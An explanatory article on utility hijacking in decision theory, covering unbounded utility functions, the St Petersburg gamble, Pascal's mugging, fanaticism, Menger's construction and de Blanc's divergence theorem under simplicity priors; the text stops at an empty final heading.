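# Utility hijacking: how improbable outcomes take over decisions when utility is unbounded

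## Utility, probability and unbounded utility functions

Utility hijacking is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. If an agent weighs each possible result by its probability, a sufficiently valuable result can determine what the agent does even though that result will almost certainly never happen. The general form of the problem requires unbounded utility, which means roughly that there is no limit to how good or bad a result can be. Mathematicians encountered a related puzzle about a game of chance in 1713, and decision theorists still disagree about how to remedy utility hijacking.

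### Expected utility

An outcome is a complete way things might turn out. A gamble, also called a "lottery" or "prospect", is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Choosing an act is in effect choosing a gamble, since most acts can have more than one outcome. The utility of an outcome is a number that measures how good the outcome is or, on the more common reading, where it ranks in the agent's preferences and how far it is from the other outcomes. The expected utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, which is the sum of each utility multiplied by its probability. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks the act for which this sum is highest.

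The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with the umbrella has utility 5, staying dry without it has utility 10, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella guarantees a utility of 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

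Changing the utilities to 4, 8 and 2 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but changes the right choice. Taking the umbrella now yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. The distances between utilities must therefore be meaningful, and a theory that relies on them needs to explain where they come from.

### Reading utility off from chances

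The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard account in 1944; Frank Ramsey had made a similar suggestion in 1926. It measures how much an agent wants something by the gambles the agent would accept in exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, which determine everything except the zero point and the unit. Those are free choices, as they are for temperature.

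This gives "twice the utility" an exact sense. Goodsell (2023) writes in *Unbounded Utility*, a dissertation on decision theory without a limit on utility, that an outcome of utility 6 is twice as important as an outcome of utility 3 because a 1/4 chance of the first contributes as much as a 1/2 chance of the second (with utility 0 filling the rest of each gamble). The phrase does not mean that anyone feels twice as happy. It also has meaning only once the zero point is fixed, since adding 1 to every utility turns 6 and 3 into 7 and 4 without changing the agent's preferences between gambles.

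Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences have such a scale behind them whenever they satisfy four conditions, or axioms. Completeness requires that the agent either prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. Independence requires that the agent's ranking of two gambles never reverses when each is mixed with the same chance of a third gamble. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. An agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function if and only if it satisfies all four axioms.

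Continuity needs the most care here because it governs how large stakes trade against small chances. If A is death, B is the status quo and C is a gain of 10 dollars, continuity implies that some chance of death is small enough to accept for the 10 dollars. Many people balk at this at first, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill they had dropped, which carries a tiny chance of death.

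Continuity rules out an outcome of infinite value, but it allows utility to be unbounded. Suppose A is a cheque for 1 dollar, B a cheque for 2 dollars, and C a prize worth infinitely much. Any positive chance of C, however small, makes a mixture of A and C better than B, and a zero chance makes it worse, so no mixture ever matches B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* concludes from this example that the axioms force the utility function to be bounded, but the example rules out only a single prize of infinite value. It leaves room for an endless series of finite prizes, each better than the one before. If A has utility 0, B has utility 1 and C has utility N, the mixture matches B when the chance of C is 1/N. That chance shrinks as N grows but is above zero for every finite N, so continuity still holds.

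Goodsell reads von Neumann and Morgenstern as setting no limit on the utility of outcomes and excluding only single gambles whose possible payoffs rise without limit. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived a bound on utility, but he needed gambles with infinitely many outcomes to do it.

### Bounded and unbounded functions

A utility function is bounded if some finite number exceeds the absolute value of every utility it assigns. It is unbounded if, for every number, some outcome has a utility of greater absolute value. An unbounded function may lack an upper limit, a lower limit or both. Rescaling a function by multiplying its utilities by a positive constant and adding any constant doesn't change whether it is bounded.

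Let x be the amount of some good, such as money or years of life, and compare three functions of it: x itself, the natural logarithm log(1 + x), and 1 − e^(−x/k). The constant k, here 1,000, sets how soon the last curve flattens.

| Amount x | Utility x | Utility log(1 + x) | Utility 1 − e^(−x/1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.632 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.99995 |
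| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | just under 1 |
| 10^100 | 10^100 | 230 | just under 1 |

The logarithm is unbounded, though it grows slowly. Going from a million units to 10^100 adds only about 216 to it. It reaches any utility M at x = e^M − 1, so a utility of 1,000 requires an x of about 2 × 10^434, which is enormous but finite. The exponential function stays below 1 for every x. Both functions rise ever more slowly, so slowing growth doesn't show that a function is bounded.

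Under the bounded function in the table, 1,000 units for certain have utility 0.632. A gamble that otherwise pays nothing cannot match that unless its chance of winning is above 63.2 percent, whatever the prize. Under a function that is unbounded above, there is no such minimum chance. For every positive probability, no matter how small, there is an outcome of finite utility good enough that this small chance of it outweighs a certain utility of 1. The agent may need a better outcome each time the probability falls, whereas a single outcome of infinite utility would outweigh the certain good at every positive probability.

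### When an infinite sum has a value

The expected utility of a gamble with finitely many outcomes is an ordinary sum and always exists, but with infinitely many outcomes it may not. The value of an infinite sum is the number, if there is one, that its running totals approach. For 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, the totals are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, which approach 1, so the sum converges. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the totals eventually exceed any number, so the sum diverges. A sum can also diverge without growing, as 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … does, because its totals alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

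An infinite sum can grow without limit even when its terms shrink towards zero. In 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, the third and fourth terms add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. Whether a sum converges depends on how fast its terms shrink. In an expected utility, each term is a probability times a utility, so the probabilities must fall fast enough to offset the rise in utility.

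When some outcomes are good and others bad, the expected utility can also depend on the order in which the terms are added. The sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to about 0.69. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the same terms add up to half of that if they are rearranged so that two negative terms follow each positive one. Outcomes have no privileged order, so an expected utility is well defined only if the order of addition makes no difference. That holds when the sum still converges after every minus sign becomes a plus. A bounded utility function guarantees this. The probabilities add up to 1, so if no utility is larger in size than M, the probability-weighted sizes cannot total more than M.

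### The St Petersburg gamble

In the classic example of divergent expected utility, a player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads and receives a prize of utility 2^n if this takes n tosses. The probability of needing exactly n tosses is 2^(−n), so each possible result contributes 2^(−n) × 2^n = 1 to the expected utility. The total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which exceeds every finite number. Yet every prize is finite, and three times out of four the player wins no more than 4. The first twenty results together contribute only 20. The rest of the expected utility comes from games of more than twenty tosses, which have a combined probability of about one in a million.

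Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem, with dice instead of a coin, in a letter to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713. Montmort replied that it presented no difficulty, but he did not work out the sum. In 1728 Gabriel Cramér put the game into its coin form and observed that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli developed the same idea in a 1738 paper in the journal of the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg, the city the game is named after. The paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), describes a pauper with a ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Daniel Bernoulli thought the pauper would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. He assumed that the utility of a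 small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, and from this he derived a logarithmic utility curve.

Cramér had offered two repairs. In one, money above some very large sum adds no utility, so utility is bounded. In the other, utility is the square root of the amount, which makes the game worth about 2.9 coins by his reckoning but leaves utility unbounded. The square root and Bernoulli's logarithm both give the game a finite value when the prizes are the sums of money he and Bernoulli had in mind. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that both fail if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for the flattening of the curve. With utility log(1 + x), prizes of about 6, 54, 2,980 and 8.9 million have utilities 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the series can continue in the same way. For any utility function that rises without limit, some list of prizes makes the game's expected utility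 infinite again. Modern authors therefore state the game in units of utility and leave the prizes unspecified.

The game's expected utility diverges even for a player who doubts the offer, as long as she gives it some positive probability of being honest. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson noted this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and the reason is that a millionth of a divergent sum still diverges. Goodsell adds that the probability of payment can even fall towards zero as the prize grows, provided it falls slowly enough. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game, arguing that anyone who offers it is a liar because nobody has an unlimited bank. For that objection to succeed, he would need to show that the probabilities fall fast, and he gives no reason to think they do.

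### Why anyone would accept an unbounded function

The case for unbounded utility is weak for money, because most people's use for it runs out, or nearly does. The case is stronger for lives. If each happy life counts for 1, a million count for a million, and utility has no limit unless there is a largest possible number of happy lives. The same holds for the length of a single life if a hundred happy years are worth twice as much as fifty. The argument doesn't require every life to count equally. Goodsell points out that utility would still be unbounded if a hundred times as many happy lives had only ten times the utility, as with the square root function.

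Goodsell gives a case where denying this has odd results. A 1/2 chance of saving ten people is surely better than saving one person for certain. Now imagine so many groups of ten that saving one person from each brings utility to 0.99 on a scale that stops at 1. A 1/2 chance of saving everybody is worth at most 0.5, so the agent must prefer to save one person from each group for certain, although it would have preferred the chance if it had considered each group separately. This is because the bounded function gives almost no value to saving the other nine tenths of the people once one tenth are safe.

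The unbounded function also has a drawback, which Goodsell acknowledges. Suppose the flourishing of humanity has utility 1 and its destruction by an asteroid has utility 0. For any positive probability, such as one in a trillion, some outcome of finite utility is so good that an agent should give up guaranteed flourishing for that chance of getting it, with the asteroid otherwise. Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for a small payment, relies on the same trade-off between probability and utility.

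## How an improbable outcome takes control of a choice

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) introduced Pascal's mugging in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. He imagined a stranger who asks for five dollars and claims to have magic powers from outside the world we know. If he doesn't get the money, the stranger threatens to use those powers to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

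The number is written in a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. A single arrow, typed here as ^, stands for exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of threes 7,625,597,484,987 levels high. A tower of only four threes already has more than 3.6 trillion digits. Four arrows repeat the three-arrow operation, so the number in the stranger's threat, 3^^^^3, is 3^^^(3^^^3).

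Yudkowsky considers a reasoner with a simplicity prior, a starting distribution that gives shorter descriptions a higher probability. The stranger's claim to have powers from outside the world takes a long description, so it starts with a tiny probability. But very few extra symbols can make the threat unimaginably larger. Yudkowsky supposes a probability written as a decimal point, then as many zeros as would fill the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction removes a few million digits from a number that has far too many digits to write down, so the product is still practically 3^^^^3.

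Yudkowsky had an artificial agent in mind. A person would probably dismiss the stranger, but a program built to multiply probabilities by utilities would act on the result. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, and he offered no solution.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) replaces the threat with a promise and uses smaller numbers. In its dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, for his wallet and offers to bring back a multiple of its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the man keeps his word at 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal answers that he is much less likely to see 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger doesn't object to this, as Baumann (2009) remarks in *Counting on numbers*. He claims instead that he can deliver any finite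 amount of utility by magic, and asks how likely it is that he has this power and will keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^(−16). After that, his probability no longer falls as the promise grows.

Pascal's utility is the number of happy days he lives, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. A promise of 10 quadrillion extra days would make the exchange fair. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18, which gives an expected gain of 10^(−16) × 10^18 − 1 = 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

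The multiplication is correct, so anyone who thinks Pascal should have kept his wallet must object to the probability, the utility function or the rule of maximizing expected utility. If Pascal's probability fell in proportion to the size of the promise, as a leverage penalty would require, the mugger would gain nothing by promising more. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* takes the dialogue as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that any view on which Pascal should pay must be wrong.

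A promise works on an agent whose utility has no upper limit, and a threat works on one whose utility has no lower limit. A person could resist one and give in to the other without being inconsistent. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) are especially doubtful that badness has a limit, because an additional year of a bad life doesn't seem to become less bad as the years add up. If they are right, the threat is harder to dismiss than the promise.

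"Utility hijacking" is not a settled term for what happens in these cases. Philosophers write about Pascal's mugging, fanaticism and recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, there is a finite payoff y such that y with probability p is better than x for sure. They note that this is nearly what Wilkinson calls fanaticism in *In defence of fanaticism*, but they avoid that word because others have used it for related views, including being willing to give up any finite good for a tiny chance of an infinite one. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, uses "fanaticism" for the view that one should make any finite sacrifice to get a tiny probability of a large enough gain, or to avoid a tiny probability of a large enough loss.

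Fanaticism concerns how an agent ranks possible gambles, so an agent can have fanatical preferences without ever facing a choice in which they matter. Hijacking also requires that the agent's available acts affect the probability of the extreme outcome.

### What must differ between two acts

Suppose an agent is choosing between acts a and b, and both have finite expected utility. Write P(s given a) for the probability of outcome s if the agent does a, and u(s) for the utility of s. Then

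EU(a) − EU(b) = the sum, over all outcomes s, of [P(s given a) − P(s given b)] × u(s).

When an agent compares two options, each outcome contributes one term to the difference in expected utility. That term is the outcome's utility multiplied by the difference in its probability between the options. An outcome controls the choice when its term is larger in size than all the other terms together. The total then has the same sign as that term, so the agent chooses as it would if it considered only that outcome.

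Let act b bring a certain gain of utility 100. Let act a bring an outcome s of utility 10^30 with probability 10^(−20), and otherwise the status quo, with utility 0. In the difference between the expected utilities of a and b, s contributes 10^(−20) × 10^30 = 10^10, the sure gain contributes −1 × 100 = −100, and the status quo contributes 0. Act a therefore comes out ahead by 9,999,999,900. The agent gives up the sure gain for a 1 in 10^20 chance of s, and otherwise gets nothing.

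Now suppose that b also has a 10^(−20) chance of s and brings the gain of 100 otherwise. The outcome s is as good as before and as probable under a, but it is now equally probable under b, so its term is zero and the agent chooses b for the gain of 100. An enormous outcome therefore affects the choice only if the agent can make it more or less likely.

The outcome itself doesn't have to be improbable either. If s has a probability of 0.3 under b and 0.3 + 10^(−20) under a, its term is 10^10, just as in the first version. A *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* makes the same point about choices in real life. A very good future and a catastrophe usually both already have some chance of happening, and an act shifts a tiny amount of probability from one to the other.

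The size of a single term depends on where zero is set on the utility scale, but the total does not. If s were the zero point, its term would vanish, and the status quo, at −10^30, would have the enormous term instead. The condition is therefore informative only when zero is set at a sensible baseline, such as what the agent will have if nothing special happens. All the examples here use that baseline.

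Several readers of Yudkowsky's post tried to escape the mugging by arguing that the relevant difference is zero. One pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause vast suffering in some other world, but it might just as easily prevent such suffering, so nobody avoids typing it. The same could be true of paying the stranger. Another reader replied that the stranger has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

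Bostrom's figures show how small a difference in probability can decide the choice. Suppose that refusing the mugger might also bring Pascal 10^18 happy days, perhaps from a benefactor who rewards refusal. If the wallet is worth one day, Pascal should refuse only if the probability of this reward is more than 99 percent of the probability that the mugger pays. If both prizes are 10^20 days, the threshold rises to 99.99 percent. The larger the stakes, the more closely the two probabilities must match for ordinary considerations to determine the choice. Yudkowsky worried that they would not match exactly, and that the tiny remaining difference would determine it instead.

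### From one large outcome to an endless series

A single outcome can outweigh everything else in a decision even when utility is bounded. If no outcome has a utility above 10^30, the example with the sure gain of 100 works as before. But a bound does limit how small the shift in probability can be. When utilities run from 0 to M, the shift must be at least 100/M to outweigh a sure gain of 100. This minimum is 0.1 when M = 1,000 but only 10^(−28) when M = 10^30, so a bound protects an agent from hijacking by small probabilities only if it is low enough.

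Fanaticism removes this minimum. Beckstead and Thomas prove that an agent that maximizes expected value is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. Without a limit, for any payoff x and any positive probability p, some finite payoff is worth more than 1/p times as much as x, so a p chance of it beats getting x for certain. If there is a limit, then for some x and some number n, no payoff is worth more than n times as much as x. At a probability of 1/n, no prize is then large enough to beat getting x for certain.

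*Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates this with charities. Charity A saves one life for certain. Charity B has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people, Charity C a 0.1 percent chance of saving 10,000, and Charity Z a 10^(−26) chance of saving 10^27. B, C and Z each save ten lives in expectation, because a proportionally larger number of people offsets each drop in probability. If utility is the number of lives saved, the agent should choose Z over A, and let one person die for a gamble that will almost certainly save no one.

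In each of these examples, one outcome controls the choice and all the sums are finite. If a gamble has infinitely many outcomes whose contributions don't shrink fast enough, its expected utility diverges. No single outcome then controls the choice, because the outcomes later in the series together outweigh it. A fanatical agent avoids this problem if it only faces gambles with finitely many outcomes.

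### Growth against shrinkage

Whether expected utility diverges depends on how fast utilities rise compared with how fast probabilities fall. Suppose a gamble has outcomes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and outcome n has probability 2^(−n). If outcome n has utility 1.5^n, utility has no upper limit, but outcome n contributes (1.5/2)^n = 0.75^n to the expected utility. Each contribution is three quarters of the one before, and together they add up to 3. If outcome n has utility 2^n, as in the St Petersburg gamble, each contribution is 1. If it has utility 4^n, the contribution is 2^n, which doubles at every step.

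| Outcomes counted | Probability of all later outcomes | Total if u = 1.5^n | Total if u = 2^n | Total if u = 4^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 2.29 | 5 | 62 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2.83 | 10 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 2.99 | 20 | 2,097,150 |

If utility grows as 1.5^n, the first ten outcomes supply about 94 percent of the expected utility. An agent that stopped counting there would be nearly right, and counting further would bring it closer. If utility grows as 2^n, the hundredth outcome adds as much to the total as the first, so the total climbs slowly but without limit.

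When utility grows as 4^n, each outcome adds more to the expected utility than all the earlier ones combined. The tenth contributes 1,024, and the first nine contribute 1,022 in total. Wherever the agent stops counting, the last and least probable outcome supplies just over half the total. Suppose the outcomes alternate between good and bad, so that the contributions are 2, −4, 8, −16, 32 and so on. The running total is then 2, −2, 6, −10, 22. If the agent is choosing between this gamble and a status quo worth zero, each further outcome it considers reverses its decision, however many it has already counted.

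*A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (Yukalov, 2021) shows that when outcome n has probability 1/2^n and utility x^n, the expected-utility sum converges if x is below 2 and diverges if x is 2 or more. Making the probabilities fall faster only raises this threshold. As long as every outcome keeps some positive probability, some utilities rise fast enough to make the sum diverge.

The case of 1.5^n also shows that an unbounded utility function doesn't make every gamble diverge, but the agent is still open to a mugger. The hundredth outcome has a utility of about 4 × 10^17, though its probability in the gamble is so small that it adds almost nothing to the expected utility. If somebody offers an act that raises this probability by one in a quadrillion, the offer is worth about 400, more than a hundred times as much as the whole gamble. An agent is safe only if probabilities fall fast enough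 to offset the growing utilities in every choice it might face, and a mugger designs the offer so that they don't. With a simplicity prior, this condition fails even without a mugger, as the mathematician Peter de Blanc proved for a wide class of unbounded functions.

### Menger's argument

If utility is the logarithm of the prize, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed, a St Petersburg gamble with prizes of 2, 4, 8 coins and so on is worth only as much as 4 coins for certain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Karl Menger's larger prizes make the expected utility infinite again. For example, with base-2 logarithms and prizes of 2^(2^n) coins (4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on), the nth prize has a utility of 2^n and a probability of 1/2^n, so each prize adds 1 to the expected utility.

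The construction works for any utility function without an upper limit. For each n, some prize has a utility of at least 2^n, because otherwise 2^n would be an upper limit. The gamble awards that prize with probability 2^(−n). Every outcome then contributes at least 1 to the expected utility, so the sum diverges. If utility is bounded above, the construction fails because beyond a certain n no prize has a utility as high as 2^n.

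Yukalov reports Menger's conclusion that the only way to resolve the paradox is to suppose that utility has an upper limit. The construction itself shows only that for every utility function without such a limit, some gamble has infinite expected utility. Someone who believes that nobody will ever face such a gamble, or that a theory of choice needn't rank it, can accept the construction and still keep an unbounded function.

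Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, claims that mathematical errors in Menger's paper invalidate its conclusion, even for Bernoulli's logarithm. Jayanth Varma replies that comparing the game with an arbitrarily large sure payoff can restore the proof. For example, a sure payment of 2^20 coins, a little over a million, has a logarithmic utility of 20. A version of Menger's game could be limited to 21 tosses and pay a single coin, with utility 0, if heads never comes up. Each of its 21 prizes contributes 1 to its expected utility, for a total of 21, so the agent prefers the game to the million coins, even though it will leave the agent with 16 coins or fewer about three times out of four.

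If the sure payment is larger, a longer game beats it in the same way. This version has only 22 possible results, all finite, so the comparison doesn't rely on an infinite sum. But it assumes that the prizes are available, and nobody could pay the largest, a number of coins with more than 600,000 digits. For an unbounded utility function over money, Menger's argument therefore shows which gambles the agent would accept if they existed. The argument matters more in practice when the good in question has no obvious limit, or when the agent cannot rule out that the limit is much higher than it thinks.

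### How the agent behaves

When one outcome controls an agent's choices, everything else serves almost as a tie-breaker. In the example where s has utility 10^30, a gain of 100 can affect the choice only if the two acts' probabilities of producing s differ by less than 10^(−28). For a gain of a million, the difference must be less than 10^(−24). Ordinary goods keep their value, but in nearly every choice they are negligible compared with the difference in the probability of s.

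The agent can look ordinary from outside. If money, health and a good reputation make s more likely, the agent will look after them as anyone else would. But it would give them up as soon as another act raised the probability of s slightly more. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar observation about agents that care above all about infinite payoffs. They find it unclear how much this would change ordinary decisions, but argue that it would greatly change the reasons for them. For example, an agent might save a drowning child because living children are slightly more likely to bring about s.

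Nobody can estimate probabilities to 28 decimal places. Even when two acts seem unrelated to s, the agent will estimate slightly different probabilities of s for each, because of guesswork, a quirk in its prior or rounding error, and that difference will determine its choice. The agent also has reason to devote nearly all its resources to improving these estimates, because a small correction is worth more to it than any other use of those resources.

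Other people can take advantage of this. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that, if he took such threats seriously, anybody could control him by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers. That is a good reason not to want to be such an agent, but it doesn't show that the agent has miscalculated. If paying one mugger attracts others, the agent should count the expected losses to them, but a large enough threat outweighs those losses too.

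### Pascal's wager and the utility monster

Pascal's wager, from which the mugging takes its name, appeared in 1670 in the *Pensées*, a collection of notes published after his death. Pascal argued that a person who is unsure whether God exists should live as a believer, since this risks something finite for the chance of an infinitely happy eternal life. If the reward has infinite utility, any positive probability of it gives an infinite expected utility, and no finite loss can outweigh it.

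This makes the wager stronger than the mugging in one respect. A small enough shift in the probability of a finite payoff is worth less than a wallet, but no shift is that small when the payoff is infinite, so ordinary goods can only break ties. The infinite payoff also makes the wager easier to criticize. A 1 percent chance of infinite utility has the same infinite expected utility as a 99 percent chance, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the better chance. Some possible gods might also reward unbelief, and Yudkowsky notes that infinite rewards on both sides are easy to cancel because they are all the same size. Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities and utilities match almost exactly. One can also escape the wager by denying that infinite value makes sense. Bostrom's Pascal raises that doubt just before he pays, and the mugger answers that his powers are "strictly finite".

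An agent that is fanatical about finite payoffs will find it hard to resist a wager on an infinite payoff if it thinks one is possible. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, above every guaranteed finite one. For any sure finite good and any small probability p, recklessness implies that a p chance of some larger finite payoff is better. If an infinite payoff is better than that larger payoff, a p chance of the infinite payoff must be better still.

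Robert Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), looks similar to utility hijacking because it also involves one enormous term in a sum. The monster gets far more utility from whatever it consumes than other people lose by giving it up, so maximizing total utility would require sacrificing everyone else to it. But Nozick's case involves no uncertainty about whether the monster exists or enjoys what it receives. He objects to adding up gains and losses across people without regard to who gets what.

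Pascal's mugging can arise even when only one person's welfare is at stake. In Bostrom's version, Pascal weighs his own happy days against each other, and nobody else has to lose anything. A theory that gives extra weight to the worst-off may protect people from a utility monster and still be fanatical, if it puts no limit on the value of helping more and more of them. A rule that ignores very small probabilities stops the mugger but doesn't protect anyone from a utility monster that we know exists.

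## Why a simplicity prior makes the sums diverge

If an agent gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express, those hypotheses include every promise and threat a mugger might make, so the agent has to consider them even if it never meets a mugger. Peter de Blanc proved that such an agent can't use expected utility to choose between acts if its utility function is unbounded and computable, meaning that some program could calculate it.

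### Probability and length of description

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to assign probabilities to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. He treated each hypothesis as a program that generates the agent's observations, and gave a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each additional bit halves the weight. A program's weight is the chance of spelling it out with ℓ tosses of a fair coin. The programs are "self-delimiting", meaning that none is the beginning of another, so their weights add up to at most 1. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

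Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, describes this prior as combining Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations, with Epicurus' principle of keeping every explanation that fits. Solomonoff's central result was that the prior's predictions rapidly approach the correct ones whenever a computable process generates the observations. The result depends on giving the true process some positive weight from the start, which is a reason to include every computable hypothesis.

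In 2000, Marcus Hutter defined an idealized agent, AIXI, that uses this prior. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) describes AIXI as considering every computable environment, giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and ignoring how much computation this takes. AIXI then picks the policy (a rule that gives an action for every history of actions and observations) with the highest expected total reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the prior, though another agent may do better in a particular environment. Every agent would be optimal in this sense if all policies had the same infinite expected reward, or if the expected reward were undefined for all of them.

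### Short descriptions of vast stakes

Most large numbers have no short description. A typical number with a million digits takes about 3.3 million bits to specify, so its weight is roughly one divided by the number itself. But a very short program can produce 10^1,000,000, which is about as long when written out, so it gets far more weight. Exceptional numbers like this make the sums diverge. Yudkowsky noted in *Pascal's Mugging* that Solomonoff's prior depends on the length of a program but not on the time or memory needed to run it.

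An act's expected utility can diverge even if the possible utilities grow only as powers of two. Let hypothesis n be that the act will bring utility 2^n, and suppose that everything in the hypothesis except n takes 100 bits to state. A simple self-delimiting code can specify n in about 2 log₂ n bits, so the hypothesis has a probability of at least about 2^(−100)/n². Its contribution to the act's expected utility is then at least about 2^(n−100)/n². This lower bound is about 8 × 10^(−30) for n = 10 and about 3 × 10^25 for n = 200. It is greater than 1 for every n from 114 onwards, so the sum diverges.

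A harsher prior would fix this example but not the general problem. If a program of ℓ bits had the weight 2^(−2^ℓ), the contributions would shrink to almost nothing. But hypotheses in which the utility is 3^^n, a tower of n threes, are about as short as those in which it is 2^n, and their contributions would still grow without limit. De Blanc's theorem rules out every such repair whose penalty a computer could calculate.

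### De Blanc's theorem

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) treats the environment as an unknown function. The agent enters a whole number, which represents its act, and gets a whole number back. Its utility depends only on the number it gets back. The agent has tried a finite set of inputs, knows what each returned, and is now considering an input it hasn't tried.

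The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results so far. The agent may consider uncomputable ones too.
- Some computable function gives, for each program that expresses one of these computable hypotheses, a positive number no greater than the hypothesis's probability.
- Utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some computable function that is also unbounded.

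The probabilities don't have to be computable, which matters because Solomonoff's prior isn't. Hutter explains that an algorithm can approach its values from below, but no algorithm can estimate them to a chosen accuracy. A lower bound is still easy to find, because any ℓ-bit program for a hypothesis guarantees it a weight of at least 2^(−ℓ). Any unbounded, computable utility function meets the condition on utility, because it can serve as its own lower bound.

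Under these assumptions, the sum that defines the expected utility of any untried input does not converge. Since bounded utilities always give a convergent sum, de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

### The proof

Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let k be the untried input. Let B(x) be the largest output that any program numbered x or lower gives for k, ignoring programs that never finish. B is a version of the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 as a simple example of something no program can compute.

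De Blanc first shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose it exceeded some computable function only finitely many times. Adding a large enough constant to that function would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. By the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, a program can use its own number. So some program, numbered p, ignores its input and returns F(p). But B(p) is the largest output among programs up to number p, including this one, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

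Any program that returns a number N for input k can be turned into a hypothesis about the environment by wrapping it in a new program. For inputs the agent has already tried, the new program returns the recorded results. For any other input, it runs the old program on k to get N, then searches through 0, 1, 2, … for the first result whose utility is guaranteed to be at least N in absolute value. The search always ends because the computable lower bound on utility is unbounded. The new program agrees with all the evidence, so it is among the agent's hypotheses. If it is correct, entering k brings a utility of at least N in absolute value.

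A computer can build the new program from the old one, so it can also calculate a lower bound on the new hypothesis's probability. Let q(x) be the largest reciprocal of this bound among old programs up to number x, rounded up. Then q is computable, so B exceeds q infinitely often.

Whenever B(j) is greater than q(j), the hypothesis built from the program that produced B(j) has a utility of at least B(j) in size and a probability of at least 1/q(j), so it contributes more than 1 in size to the expected utility. This happens for infinitely many different hypotheses, because the payoffs B(j) grow without limit. A sum converges only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the expected utility doesn't converge.

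### An example with small machines

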